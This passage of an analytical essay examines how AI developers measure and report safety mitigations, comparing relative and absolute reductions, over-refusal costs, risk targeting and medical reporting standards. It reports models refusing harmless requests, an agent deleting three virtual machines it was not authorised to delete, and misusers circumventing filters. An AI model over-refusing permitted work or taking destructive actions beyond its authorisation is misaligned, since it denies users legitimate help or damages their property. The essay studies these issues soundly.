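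The worry about overestimation is well supported. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to treat a patient depended on the scale used to describe the same benefit. The argument from decisions also seems right, though incomplete. A company deciding whether a filter is worth its cost needs to know how many harms the filter would prevent, which it can't work out from "60%" alone.

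But the tutoring company needs the absolute reduction for its own users, not for those in the trial. For most filters, the best way to estimate it is to multiply the relative reduction from the trial by the company's own baseline. If the developer had published only "6 fewer per 1,000", the company could not have done this calculation. So Hoefer and Krauss have the better conclusion, even if Sprenger and Stegenga are right about which figure the company should base its decision on.

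The Russian roulette example suggests that no single measure of causal strength is best for every mechanism. The gun is equally deadly in every population, but the absolute difference makes it look weaker where people are already likely to die.

### Why results drift

A result can also go out of date on the service where the developer measured it. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehavior rates across several versions of GPT-5. For the median category, the rate varied more within the life of one version than from one version to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' hidden instructions during these periods, so changes in use explain only part of the variation. Still, a baseline from August could be wrong by October, and so could any absolute reduction calculated from it.

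They say use changes for reasons including seasons, world events, new applications and new tools that connect to the chatbot. They also tested how well old conversations predict current misbehavior, using WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average for recent models, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat users may also have differed from ChatGPT users, so the age of the conversations is probably not the only reason for the gap.

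Users adapt to the mitigation. People whose requests are refused learn to rephrase them, and people who find a chatbot more careful may start trusting it with more dangerous questions. Much of this adaptation would not show up in a trial of a few weeks.

Misusers adapt on purpose. During a trial on 1% of users, few people know that a new filter exists. After the launch, thousands may look for gaps, and it takes only one of them to publish a method that works. A 60% reduction in harm to ordinary users could therefore last for years while a 60% reduction in deliberate misuse disappears within weeks. (No published trial seems to have measured this difference.)

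Effects can also spread from one arm of a trial to the other. Suppose misusers would produce 100 harmful outputs in each arm, and a filter blocks half of those in its own arm. If 20 of the blocked attempts then succeed from second accounts in the control arm, the developer will count 50 harmful outputs against 120. The measured reduction is then 58%, although the filter blocks only 50%. Spillover can also make a measure look less effective than it is. If people in the mitigation arm pass on better advice to friends in the control arm, fewer of those friends will come to harm, and the difference in injuries between the arms will understate the effect.

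A new version of the model can change both the absolute and the relative effect of a mitigation. Suppose the old model produces 10 harmful outputs per 1,000 users and the filter catches 6 of them. The developer then trains a new model on the same kinds of examples that it used to build the filter. The new model avoids 5 of the 6 outputs that the filter would have caught, but only 1 of the other 4. The unchanged filter catches 1 of the 4 harmful outputs that remain, so its relative effect falls from 60% to 25% and its absolute effect falls from 6 per 1,000 users to 1.

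A developer can watch for this with a filter without withholding protection from anyone. It can log what the filter blocks, have people review samples of the blocked outputs and the outputs that got through, and use these each month to recalculate the share of harmful outputs caught. This won't show how users react to being blocked, and it can't be done when the safety measure is a newly trained model, because there is no record of what the old model would have written. In those cases, the developer would have to replay conversations or run another trial.

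## Who benefits, and who bears the costs?

Even when a company knows how many harms a filter would prevent, it still has to weigh how bad those harms are against the over-refusals before deciding whether to switch the filter on. The people who avoid the harms may not be the ones who get refused.

### Whom does a mitigation protect?

When a chatbot encourages self-harm, reinforces a delusion or gives false information about a medicine, the user is the person most likely to suffer. The user also experiences both the benefits and the drawbacks of a mitigation, so "harms prevented per 1,000 users" is a sensible measure of the benefit.

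With misuse, most of the people at risk are third parties. A filter that stops a fraudster from writing convincing emails does nothing for the fraudster, and the people it protects may never have used a chatbot. Suppose that five of a service's 10 million users would each defraud 1,000 people with its help, and a filter stops three of them. (All the examples in this section without a source are invented.) The filter spares 3,000 victims, or 0.3 per 1,000 users, but 0.3 per 1,000 isn't any user's expected benefit. If another 10 million harmless users join, it drops to 0.15, although the filter protects as many people as before. It makes more sense to estimate the total harm to other people:

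harm averted = people who attempt it × fall in their chance of success × harm per success

Here that is 5 × 60% × 1,000 = 3,000.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure how much AI adds to people's ability to do harm. They propose testing people on safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, then dividing their performance with AI by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. Like a percentage reduction reported alone, this ratio doesn't show the starting rate, so developers also need the success rates themselves to work out what a mitigation prevents.

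Mistakes by AI agents can hurt the user or somebody else. In a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work on one. If the user owned that machine, the user bore the loss, but it could have been a colleague's. A developer that counts such errors should record whose property the agent damaged, because the two cases would look the same in a count per user.

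### How bad is a harm compared with an over-refusal?

When users get both the protection and the over-refusals, a developer can compare them by calculating the net benefit:

net benefit = harms averted × weight of a harm − extra over-refusals × weight of an over-refusal

Only the ratio of the two weights affects whether the result is positive. So let an over-refusal have a weight of 1 and a harm a weight of w, the number of over-refusals that would be as bad as one harm.

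On the invented platform with three levels of risk, a mitigation prevents 0.6 harms per 1,000 users in the low-risk group, 6 in the middle-risk group and 120 in the high-risk group. Suppose it also causes 2 extra over-refusals per 1,000 users in every group. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 users.

| w | Low-risk users | Middle group | High-risk users | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
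| 1 | −1.4 | 4 | 118 | 0.28 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 10 | 238 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 4 | 58 | 1,198 | 20.8 |

Low-risk users break even when w, the badness of a harm relative to an over-refusal, is 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3, and they lose on balance when it is lower. High-risk users gain unless w is below 1/60. The average effect over all users is positive once w exceeds 0.88, so for any w between 0.88 and 3.3 the mitigation looks worthwhile on average even though nine-tenths of users would be better off without it.

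Whether users gain therefore depends on the kind of harm prevented. Dangerous advice about suicide is surely far more than 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, so everybody gains. A mildly flattering answer might be no worse than a refusal, in which case most users lose. Unnecessary refusals also vary in severity. A stock refusal is worse for someone who has finally told a chatbot about a suicidal thought than for someone who asked it to write a joke.

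Mitigations against misuse nearly always leave an honest user worse off on net, because that user gets the over-refusals while other people get the protection. Such a mitigation can still be worthwhile, so the developer should compare the total harm it prevents to outsiders with the total burden it places on users.

### How many harmless requests do safeguards block?

An estimate of two extra over-refusals per 1,000 users a month is probably optimistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens conversations for help with weapons such as chemical and biological ones. In one month of live traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the system it replaced. That implies an earlier rate of about 0.38% and an absolute fall of about 3.3 refusals per 1,000 harmless queries. This is a rare case in which readers can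 work out both the relative and the absolute change.

If 1,000 people each send 100 harmless queries a month, an over-refusal rate of 0.05% means 50 over-refusals a month. If the mitigation on the invented platform caused that many, low-risk users would be worse off on balance unless a harm was at least 83 times as bad as an over-refusal.

An average of 0.05% could also mean a heavy burden on a few people. If all the refusals fell on chemists and biologists who send 1% of the harmless queries, 5% of their harmless queries would fail. Anthropic did something like this on purpose with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model it released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and says it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.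 After researchers found a way around the filters, a further update flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

In biology, Anthropic went further and launched the model with almost all queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a refined filter later cut biology-related "fallbacks", where a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in its testing. A fallback burdens users less than a refusal. Anthropic gave no starting rate, and the 85% averages over users with very different experiences. Patients asking about a lab result should now rarely see a fallback. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger one, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

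People who defend against misuse can be among those who lose most from safety measures. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave AI models 200 items to screen for biological danger, half of them harmless and half standing in for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of the 100 harmless items and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The two larger models refused more of the toxin stand-ins, 57 and 71, which the screening was meant to catch. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, similarly argues that restricted models slow down people responding to a cyberattack, while the attackers have no such limits. The argument comes from Cisco, which sells security services, but it is plausible. OpenAI reports that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than before, and concedes that they can create friction for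 harmless users. It doesn't say how much of the blocked activity was harmless.

Developers shouldn't take the over-refusal rate for these calculations from a standard test. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested several defenses on 1,000 harmless queries from real users and on 200 harmless prompts written to include sensitive words. Over-refusal was consistently worse on the prompts with sensitive words than on the real queries.

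Some models often refuse harmless requests without providing much protection. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

A developer may still have to accept more unsafe answers to reduce over-refusals, because the 21 models differ in quality, which could hide a trade-off within each one. On OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but it gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe requests, up from 4.2%. Suppose that users send 1,000 harmless requests for every severe one, and that the test rates hold in live use. The change then avoids 4,800 over-refusals for each extra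 unsafe answer, so it does more good than harm unless an unsafe answer is more than 4,800 times as bad as an over-refusal. Help with a biological weapon could easily be that bad, although OpenAI also runs separate monitors to block dangerous answers from the model.

### Everyone, or only people at high risk?

If low-risk users lose on balance, the obvious response is to give the mitigation only to people who need it. On the invented platform, a perfect prediction of risk would allow the following choices:

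| Who gets the mitigation | Harms averted | Extra over-refusals | Net benefit if w = 1 | Net benefit if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 users | 228 | 200 | 28 | 2,080 |
| The riskiest 10% | 174 | 20 | 154 | 1,720 |
| The riskiest 1% | 120 | 2 | 118 | 1,198 |

Targeting the riskiest 10% of users is better than treating everyone if w is below 3.3, the point at which low-risk users break even. For more serious harms, where w is above 3.3, treating everyone is better because the small benefits to many low-risk users add up.

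In practice, predictions miss some of the people at high risk. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a risk score could identify the platform's 1,000 high-risk users with the same 78% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate. This is a generous assumption, since it is easier to judge what a conversation contains than what will happen to a person. The score would find 780 of the high-risk users, miss 220, and wrongly flag 990 other people. Most of the people flagged would not be at high risk, and targeting only the flagged users would avert about 95 harms, compared with 228 from treating everyone.

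The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. Zhang and colleagues' method assigns a priority for human review, so a false alarm may only waste a reviewer's time. But a user wrongly targeted for a more restricted service could be stuck with it for months.

Flagging a user can harm them even when the flag is correct. Someone who notices that the chatbot has become guarded may conclude that the company has labelled them as unstable, which would be painful to believe while depressed. The risk score could also leak. Users will learn what triggers the restrictions, and if mentioning suicide makes the chatbot less useful, some will stop mentioning it. A mitigation that applies to everyone all the time doesn't create this incentive. Suppose a fifth of the 1,000 high-risk users hide their distress. The targeted mitigation then averts 96 harms instead of 120. If the chatbot also gives those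 200 people worse advice because it no longer knows about their situation, and their risk rises from 20% to 25%, another ten come to harm.

For misuse, developers have started to do the reverse, restricting everyone and lifting the limits for people they trust. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI runs similar programs, partly because it considers action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" that can catch legitimate defenders. This gives honest users a reason to identify themselves instead of hiding, and it relieves the people who bear most of the cost. It works less well for a student or an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them.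 (OpenAI's cybersecurity program accepts individuals, but its biology program is for organizations.)

### Targeting by age

Age-based protection is the largest real example of targeting in 2026. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT estimates users' ages and automatically applies stronger safeguards on subjects such as self-harm, body image and romantic roleplay when it estimates that a user is under 18. In August the company began rolling out a version for ages 13 to 17 worldwide. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cautions that age prediction and automated protections have limits.

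A further change in October combined targeted and universal rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when there is no sign of violent intent. It will also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks. This split is reasonable in terms of net benefit. Many adults have good reasons to ask how an alarm system works, so a universal ban would cause many over-refusals. Few people of any age need a detailed account of a massacre, and limiting that detail mostly protects third parties.

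Mistakes in predicting age affect teenagers and adults differently. Suppose a service has 100,000 teenagers and 900,000 adults, and its predictor correctly identifies 90% of the teenagers but mistakes 5% of the adults for teenagers. Then 10,000 teenagers get the adult version, and 45,000 adults get the teenage version, where they make up a third of the users. At OpenAI, a misclassified adult can get the full service back by confirming their age through an outside company, Persona, but gives up some privacy to do so. Teenagers who want to avoid the limits have a reason to write like adults.

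Parental alerts create a similar incentive. According to Constantin, since July OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence, and it also notifies parents of some signs of possible self-harm. An alert could save a life, but teenagers who fear their parents could also learn not to tell the chatbot anything.

Age has one advantage over a score based on distress, because being 15 carries no stigma. But age is a crude guide to risk, since most teenagers are not in crisis and many people in crisis are adults.

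### The largest gain and the highest remaining risk

On the invented platform, high-risk users gain most from the mitigation and are still at the highest risk afterwards, at 80 per 1,000. In other cases, one group gains most and another is left at the highest risk. Suppose a suicide filter works well in English and poorly in Portuguese:

| Users in crisis | Harmed per 1,000 without the filter | With it | Absolute reduction | Remaining risk |
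|---|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers | 200 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Portuguese speakers | 150 | 120 | 30 | 120 |

The English speakers benefit most, but the Portuguese speakers are now three times as likely as them to be harmed. A developer that reported only who benefits most would leave this out, even though the Portuguese speakers probably have the stronger claim on its next effort. People still face the remaining risk, however much worse the old version was. A large gain can also just reflect a very poor starting point, so judging fairness by gains would reward a developer for having once served a group badly.

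Remaining risk is a limited guide because it doesn't show whether anyone knows how to reduce it, and a developer with a fixed budget might prevent more harm elsewhere. It also doesn't justify withholding the filter from English speakers, which would make the groups more equal without helping anybody.

The best recent evidence on remaining risk among vulnerable people comes from simulations. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play six people in suicidal crisis, from teenagers to an elderly person, in 960 conversations with public chatbots. An AI judge counted harmful behaviors such as validating hopelessness or discouraging professional care. Companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviors per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general chatbots. The general chatbots ranged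 from 12.0 for Grok 4.3 to 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. When the simulated person had moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the companion apps were much more likely to glorify suicide or supply methods.

If these conversations are a fair guide, someone in crisis who switched from an average companion app to GPT-5.5 would encounter 13 fewer harmful behaviors per conversation, a reduction of 86%. Yet 48.3% of GPT-5.5's conversations and 46.7% of Claude's still contained at least one. Liao and colleagues regard these as isolated misjudgments rather than a sustained pattern, and the low averages mostly support that view, but a single bad answer can endanger someone who has a plan. The figures call for caution because real people may not behave like the simulated ones, and the judge, GPT-5.4, came from the same company as one of the safest models. Only two of the six characters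 were teenagers, so protections based on age would not help the other four.

The UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o provides the most useful evidence on real people, because it randomized a safety measure and then followed up with participants. About half of those who discussed a personal problem talked to a chatbot with safety instructions based partly on methods from psychological therapy, and the rest talked to one with minimal instructions. Luettgau and colleagues found that the safety instructions made the chatbot give slightly less advice, but had no detectable effect on how often it gave harmful advice, whether people followed its advice, or their well-being two to three weeks later.

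This is weak evidence that safety prompts don't work. Harmful messages were so rare that a simple comparison of participants had only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect even if the prompts had halved the number of people affected. And because a filter caught those messages, the trial couldn't measure how they affect people.

The trial shows why a count of injured users needs a control group. In every arm, including the one that chatted about hobbies, about 6% to 8% of participants developed signs of depression or anxiety or got clearly worse by the follow-up. Without the comparison, a developer might have blamed the advice for all these cases. Luettgau and colleagues also found that younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice, so a harmful answer could injure more people in those groups. Even among participants who rated their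 problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

For ethical and safety reasons, the trial studied a single short conversation in the general population rather than among people in crisis, who probably have the highest remaining risk. A developer can't ethically leave people in crisis without a safeguard just to have a control group, but it could randomly assign them to one of two safeguards that clinicians consider equally acceptable. It could then ask those who agree to a follow-up how they are a few weeks later.

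## What should an evaluation report say?

After working out who benefits and who is worse off, a developer still has to publish the result in a form readers will understand. Medical researchers have spent decades testing how patients and doctors respond to different ways of stating the same benefit from a drug or screening test. Readers of a chatbot evaluation have to do the same arithmetic, though the wording could affect them more or less than it did in the medical studies.

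### How readers respond to each format

Cochrane's 2011 review, *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, combines 35 studies of how people respond to the same risks presented in different formats. The table compares three formats for presenting a treatment's benefit. Differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the first format scored higher.

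| Comparison | Understanding | How large the benefit seemed | How persuasive it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The relative figure made the same benefit seem larger and more persuasive than the absolute one did. The difference in persuasiveness was 0.66, which means roughly that a typical person shown the relative figure was more persuaded than three-quarters of those shown the absolute one. But people understood the two about equally well, so switching to absolute figures won't by itself make readers understand a result. The number needed to treat was the hardest to understand and made the benefit seem smallest.

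Health professionals and the public reacted similarly. None of the studies included policymakers or measured what people did afterwards. These gaps matter for AI because the most important readers of a safety report may be regulators and managers.

A more recent review of 101 studies of the general public, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), supports this. In 14 of 17 findings, people were more willing to act when shown a relative figure than when shown a pair of risks or the difference between them. This held whether the relative figure appeared alone or with other statistics, so publishing absolute figures alongside relative ones may not remove this effect.

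*The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports the largest single experiment here, a randomized trial in which 2,978 people imagined having high cholesterol and deciding whether to take a statin. The drug would cut their ten-year risk of heart disease from 6% to 4.2%. Participants first rated how much they would mind heart disease, a daily pill and a monthly cost of $50, then saw the benefit in one of six formats. Of those shown the relative reduction, 74% chose the drug, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups shown absolute formats.

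The relative format raised the share of people choosing the drug by about 20 percentage points, both among people with weak reasons to take it and among those with strong reasons. We can't tell what share should have chosen it, since the right choice depends on what people care about. The participants were volunteers making a hypothetical choice, and most were highly educated.

Other studies show more directly that people misread percentages. *Misleading communication of risk* (Gigerenzer, Wegwarth and Feufel, 2010) discusses the claim that mammography cuts deaths from breast cancer by 20% or 25%, which means a fall from about five deaths to four per 1,000 women. In a survey of about 5,000 women in nine European countries, 92% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold or didn't know it. When asked what a 25% reduction meant, 31% of 150 gynaecologists answered that 25 or 250 fewer women in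 every 1,000 screened would die.

Absolute figures can confuse people too. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, asked 101 dentists about an imaginary gum treatment. Without treatment, 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth, compared with 3 with the treatment and 2 with the treatment plus antibiotics. The dentists had to say how many patients in 100 each option would save from losing teeth, and the correct answers were 1 and 2. Only 31% of the dentists given absolute numbers got both right, compared with 25% of those given relative reductions.

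When asked how many patients a treatment would save from losing teeth, dentists told of a 25% or 50% reduction often answered 25 or 50, ignoring the baseline. Many of those given absolute numbers answered 97 and 98, because they counted every patient who kept their teeth as saved by the treatment. Overestimates of 20 patients or more were still less common with absolute numbers (45% against 69%). Similarly, someone told only that 995 users in 1,000 were safe without a filter and 998 with it could credit the filter with protecting all 998. A developer should therefore also state the difference, which is 3 users in 1,000.

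### Benefits as percentages, harms as rates

Mismatched framing means describing a treatment's benefits on one scale and its harms on another, usually the benefits as a percentage and the harms as an absolute rate. Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing* describes a leaflet that stated that hormone replacement therapy reduced the risk of colon cancer by 50% but increased the risk of breast cancer by six in 1,000. Most readers would conclude that the benefit was larger. But halving the risk of colon cancer prevents more than six cases per 1,000 women only if more than 12 in 1,000 would otherwise get it. Fewer than 12 would have, so the therapy caused more cases of breast cancer than it prevented of colon cancer.

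Mismatched reporting of benefits and harms is common even in good journals. *Improving depiction of benefits and harms*, a brief review of leading medical journals, found that one in three studies reporting both used different measures for them. Straight Statistics, apparently describing the same review, says it covered the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* from 2004 to 2006. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* cites a study that found mismatched reporting in about half of cancer screening guidelines.

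AI developers can easily do the same. In its July 2026 system card, OpenAI lists the six most important things to know about GPT-5.6. One is the roughly tenfold rise in blocked cyber activity mentioned earlier. Another is that the model goes beyond what users intended more often than its predecessor, "though absolute rates remain low". OpenAI gives a ratio without a baseline for the improvement, but for the setback it gives no ratio and says only that the absolute rates are low. The two results concern different risks, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, but a reader of the list will probably conclude that the improvement is large and the setback small, which neither statement supports.

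### What the medical standard requires

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to medicine's main reporting standard, asks researchers to report the result in each group and, when the primary outcome is a yes-or-no event, to give both the relative and the absolute effect, each with a confidence interval. In one of its model examples, 31.9% of patients in the early-treatment group died or still needed oxygen by a set date, compared with 38.2% in the delayed-treatment group. The example gives the risk ratio as 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93) and the difference as 6.3 percentage points (2.7 to 9.9).

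Under the standard, researchers should also report all side effects, not only those above some threshold, on both scales where appropriate, and say whether they counted events or people with at least one event. For an AI filter, this means reporting over-refusals as fully as the harms the filter prevents.

Most medical trials don't follow the advice to give both measures. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did. Abstracts, which many people read instead of the full article, give both even less often. *Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* looked at the abstracts of 207 articles on treatments in leading journals, and only six reported both a ratio and a difference.

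Printing both measures adds only one line to a developer's report, and it spares readers a calculation they may get wrong. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* says that the event rate in each arm plus either measure arguably gives the full picture. This is true for a statistician, who can calculate the missing measure in seconds, but most of the dentists got it wrong even though they had enough information to calculate it.

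The number needed to treat is easier to leave out. Murad, Falck-Ytter and colleagues (2025) propose that people stop using it to make decisions, partly because its confidence interval makes no sense when a result isn't statistically significant. Suppose a small trial finds 2.8 fewer harmed users per 1,000, with an interval from 6.5 fewer to 0.9 more. The number needed to treat is 357, but its interval runs from 154 up to infinity, then covers one extra harm for every 1,111 or more users. "Between 6.5 fewer and 0.9 more per 1,000" gives the same information and is much easier to read.

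### A minimum report

An AI developer can adopt the medical standard whether or not a regulator requires it. It should also report the errors of any automated grader and whether the safety measure protects the user or someone else, which medical trial reports don't usually need to explain. Finally, it should show the benefit by predicted risk, which medical trial reports rarely do. Of the 31 risk-modelling analyses that Selby and colleagues found, only two came from a trial's initial analysis, and the rest were later reanalyses. A developer can plan this analysis from the start.

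The table shows a minimum report for the invented 400,000-user filter trial described earlier. It adds invented results for over-refusals and grading. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design | Randomized trial of a filter, 200,000 users per arm, everyone counted in the arm they started in |
| Unit and period | Users who received at least one harmful output in one month |
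| Rates in both arms | 5.0 per 1,000 without the filter, 2.2 with it |
| Effect | 2.8 fewer per 1,000 (2.4 to 3.2), or 56% lower (51% to 61%) |
| Highest-risk quarter of users | From 16.0 to 7.0 per 1,000: 9.0 fewer (7.7 to 10.3), or 56% lower (50% to 61%) |
| Other three-quarters | From 1.33 to 0.57 per 1,000: 0.76 fewer (0.54 to 0.98), or 57% lower (45% to 67%) |
| Cost | Users with at least one over-refusal: from 30 to 42 per 1,000, 12 more (10.8 to 13.2), or 40% higher (36% to 45%), with the same rise in both risk groups |
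| Grader error | Human reviewers, unaware of the arm, confirmed every flag; the AI grader misses about 10% of affected users in each arm |
| Remaining risk | 2.2 per 1,000 overall, 7.0 per 1,000 in the highest-risk quarter |
| Who is protected | The users themselves; no evidence on third parties, or on people who joined less than a month before the trial |

The usual summary, "Our new filter reduced harmful outputs by 56%," leaves unclear whether 56% refers to outputs or users, and it omits the information a reader needs to decide whether the filter is worth having. With the longer report, a reader can divide 12 by 2.8 and find that about four more users meet an over-refusal for each user spared a harmful output. The figure is 1.3 in the highest-risk quarter of users and about 16 among everyone else. Whether that's a good trade depends on the harm.

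Because the grader misses the same share of affected users in both arms, the relative reduction is still 56%, but the true absolute reduction is about 3.1 per 1,000 instead of 2.8. If it missed 15% of affected users with the filter and 10% without it, the relative reduction would be 53%. A developer could include both calculations in the report, because readers can't easily judge how much the grader's errors matter.

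A developer with room for only one sentence could write: "Over a month, 5.0 in 1,000 users received a harmful output without the filter and 2.2 with it, a 56% reduction, while 12 more users in 1,000 had a harmless request refused." This is longer than the usual summary but fits in a blog post.

The report should also describe benefits and drawbacks in the same way. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when its risk is described as "3 more" on top of a baseline of 10 in 100 than when it is described as 13 in 100 compared with 10 in 100. A developer could therefore make over-refusals sound milder by reporting them as an increase while reporting harms as two rates. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* also reports that people compare risks more easily when the denominator is the same,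 so the table gives every figure per 1,000 users.

Charts can also exaggerate an effect. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence in their review that a difference looks larger when a graphic shows only the people affected. Five red icons beside two look like a dramatic improvement, but the same change looks as small as it is for a typical user when each picture shows all 1,000 people, most of them in grey.

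### Can absolute figures mislead too?

An evaluation report should print totals next to rates, especially when a company describes a rate of harm as low. Absolute rates alone can make a large effect look small. A reader who sees "2.8 fewer per 1,000" may think that the filter hardly matters, but on a service with 50 million users it would spare 140,000 people a month. The reader might also dismiss the remaining 2.2 per 1,000, which is 110,000 people a month. Printing only the total would be just as bad, because almost any rate produces a frightening number on a service that large.

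Totals show the benefit of a good filter without exaggerating it. Some people would still defend the relative figure because it makes managers more likely to pay for a filter worth having. Doctors have argued similarly about screening. According to Straight Statistics, the Austrian Association of Physicians asked its members in 2006 to remove a leaflet that explained the benefits and risks more plainly, because it thought the leaflet would discourage women from attending. But the argument works equally well for a useless filter, and a manager who approves filters on bare percentages will end up paying for some useless ones.

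A developer can also choose the denominator that suits it. Suppose that users in the invented trial send 200 messages a month on average and that each affected user receives one harmful output. The same result could then appear in any of these forms:

| Denominator | Without the filter | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million messages | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| 1,000 users in a month | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
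| 1,000 users in a year | 58 | 26 | 32 |

The last row assumes that everyone has the same risk and that each month is independent. The yearly figures would be lower if the same people were harmed repeatedly. A company that wanted to advertise its filter would report the effect per year, while one that wanted to play down the remaining harm would report it per message. It's unclear how much the choice of unit sways readers. In one of the studies that Benda and colleagues reviewed, people worried less about rare side effects when the rates were given per 100 rather than per 1,000, but another study found no difference.

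Relative figures avoid some of this problem because the reduction is about 55% in every row, but that is only because harms here are rare and spread out. Developers can guard against it better by setting the unit and period before the trial, using them for drawbacks as well as benefits, and publishing the numbers of users, messages and harmful outputs in each arm. Readers who prefer a different denominator can then calculate most of the alternatives.

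### Privacy, misuse and noise

Results by risk group come from sensitive information about users, but a report can publish them without revealing that information. In the invented trial, each risk group contains at least 100,000 people, and nobody can learn from the table which group Ana is in. But if a report showed three harmed users in a small group, such as teenagers who write in a rare language, someone might guess who they were. Merging small groups usually solves this, as long as readers can't work out a missing group's results by subtracting the published ones from the total.

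Reporting is harder for measures against misuse. If a developer reports that its filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests in English and 20% in another language, attackers learn which language to use. I think the developer should give this breakdown to outside evaluators who can keep it confidential, and publish the overall effect with a note that it has withheld the breakdown. The drawback is that the public has to trust the evaluators. Developers have no similar reason to hide how well a chatbot treats people in distress in different languages, because those people aren't trying to get around the filter and would benefit from knowing.

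Many individualized estimates are too noisy to report. Selby and colleagues judged only about a third of claims from effect models to be credible, so a developer shouldn't publish a separate estimate for every kind of user just because software can produce one. The minimum report includes only the observed results in a few large groups defined by one risk score.

How much a report can say about who benefited depends on the size of the trial. With a tenth as many users, the invented trial would give intervals of roughly 4.8 to 13.2 fewer users harmed per 1,000 in the highest-risk quarter and 0.1 to 1.5 fewer among everyone else, so the difference would still be clear. With a hundredth as many, about ten users would be harmed without the filter and four with it, and even the average effect would be uncertain. The developer should then report the average effect with its interval and say that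 the trial was too small to show who benefited.

### When an average is enough

A report can give only the average effect when no plausible difference in effect between users would change the decision. Similarly, Selby and colleagues count variation in a treatment's effect as clinically important only if it is large enough to support different recommendations for different patients.

In the lowest-risk quarter of the invented trial, the filter spares only 0.26 users per 1,000 a harmful output and over-refuses 12, so it benefits this group only if a harmful output is more than about 46 times as bad as an over-refusal. Instructions for suicide surely are that bad, so the average effect is enough for deciding to launch a filter against them. For flattering answers, the decision depends on the group, which can't be seen from the average.

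In a more extreme version of Kent and colleagues' hypothetical treatment with side effects, the five-year risk falls from 30% to 23.5% for the sickest quarter of patients and rises from 2% to 2.5% for everybody else. Taken alone, the fall in average risk from 9% to 7.75% looks like a good reason to treat everyone, although three-quarters of the patients would be better off without the treatment.

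An average can also be enough to decide whether to launch a measure but not enough for the next decision. The developer of the suicide filter can decide whether to switch it on without results by risk group, but needs them to find out that 7 in 1,000 of its highest-risk users still receive a harmful output every month.
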